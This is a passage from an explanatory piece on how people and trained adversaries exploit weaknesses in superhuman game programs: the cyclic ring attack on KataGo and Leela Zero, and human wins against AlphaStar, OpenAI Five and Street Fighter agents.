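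Defending against the cyclic attack is much easier than carrying it out, because a defender only has to notice that the ring of stones is in danger and make one saving move, while the attacker has to build the whole trap. Tseng and colleagues say that people understand the attack well enough to teach novices how to avoid it.

### Why a person may transfer the attack better

The trained cyclic adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, and Pelrine won 6 of 9, a gap too wide to be explained by chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits per move against the adversary and only 4,096 in the nine games against Pelrine. But Pelrine also won at 100,000 visits.

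One possible explanation is that the adversary learned only from games against KataGo, so it was never penalized for leaving open an escape route that KataGo never used. Strong players who have watched its games say that it often reaches a winning position, makes a mistake that gives up the win, and still wins because KataGo doesn't punish the mistake. Another program may punish it, even by accident.

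Unlike adversarial policies, human attackers usually close off every escape once they have a winning position, including escapes the program shows no sign of taking. If the program has a 5% chance of escaping at each opportunity, cutting the number of opportunities from 57 to 10 raises the trap's chance of success from about 5% to 60%.

A person can also change the plan during the game, whereas the adversary's search keeps predicting KataGo's replies even when the opponent is Leela Zero. The adversary is still better at beating KataGo itself, because it has learned which moves KataGo is likely to play while the trap is being built. Most people who try the attack haven't had that practice, and KataGo's moves often break their ring by chance.

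The human advantage probably depends on whether someone can put the idea behind the attack into words. "Surround the stones that surround you" applies to any program that misjudges rings. The pattern of the gift attack can also be described, but its success against a program that uses search depends on small differences in how KataGo values moves across the board, and the person did worse than the adversary in that setting.

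### Exploits that people found for themselves

KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups was known before the adversary existed. Wu says in the forum discussion that he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo on such groups in about 2020 or 2021, soon after the weakness first came to light, and that they all misjudged them. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who used it to win games before their attack. To exploit the weakness, an attacker also needs a reliable way to make the program build a ring, which the adversary learned through training. A determined group of players might have worked this out, but few people may have known there was anything to look for.

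Players have found narrower weaknesses without a trained adversary. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer program with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. For their second game, the team asked Li to avoid that opening, and the program won. The Flying Dagger gave Li a large early lead, but he still had to play accurately to keep it. The opening therefore helps a professional beat a program of about equal strength, but would be of little use to a novice.

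In StarCraft, the professional Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, lost five games to early versions of AlphaStar before winning an exhibition game in January 2019. He kept flying a small force in and out of AlphaStar's base, and it repeatedly pulled its army back to respond. This looks like an exploit discovered during play, but it is one game, and DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days. The later AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to look for exploits and repeat them.

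OpenAI gave the public a better chance to find exploits in April 2019, when it let anyone play OpenAI Five, its program for the team game *Dota 2*, for several days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, with 42 wins between them. At most 13 of those wins were repeat wins by the same team, so no easily copied exploit spread among the players. However, the average team played only two or three games, far fewer than Pelrine needed for the continuous attack.

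People had more success against weaker programs. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the fighting game *Street Fighter II* with several methods, including a league like AlphaStar's. A new exploiter trained against each frozen agent won between 88% and 100% of its games on average. Against human players, the agents could defend when attacked but lost "rather consistently" to simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and landing well-timed low kicks.

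Ding doesn't say how many people took part, how good they were or how many games they won. The agents were also far from superhuman, since the game's built-in opponents could beat most of the best ones. The human wins therefore show that people can find a simple winning tactic against a mediocre agent without help from a trained exploiter. They don't show whether people could do the same against a program that normally beats everyone.

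Beating a strong program doesn't always involve an exploit. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, for years the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap. He reportedly won by playing well, without a cyclic attack or similar trick. The result surprised people who had thought KataGo was further ahead, though three games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

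Shin needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, could beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The bot Pelrine faced in early 2023 may not yet have been trained on ring positions. By the time of Shin's match, KataGo's training had included such positions for more than three years, so Pelrine's nine-stone win might no longer be possible.
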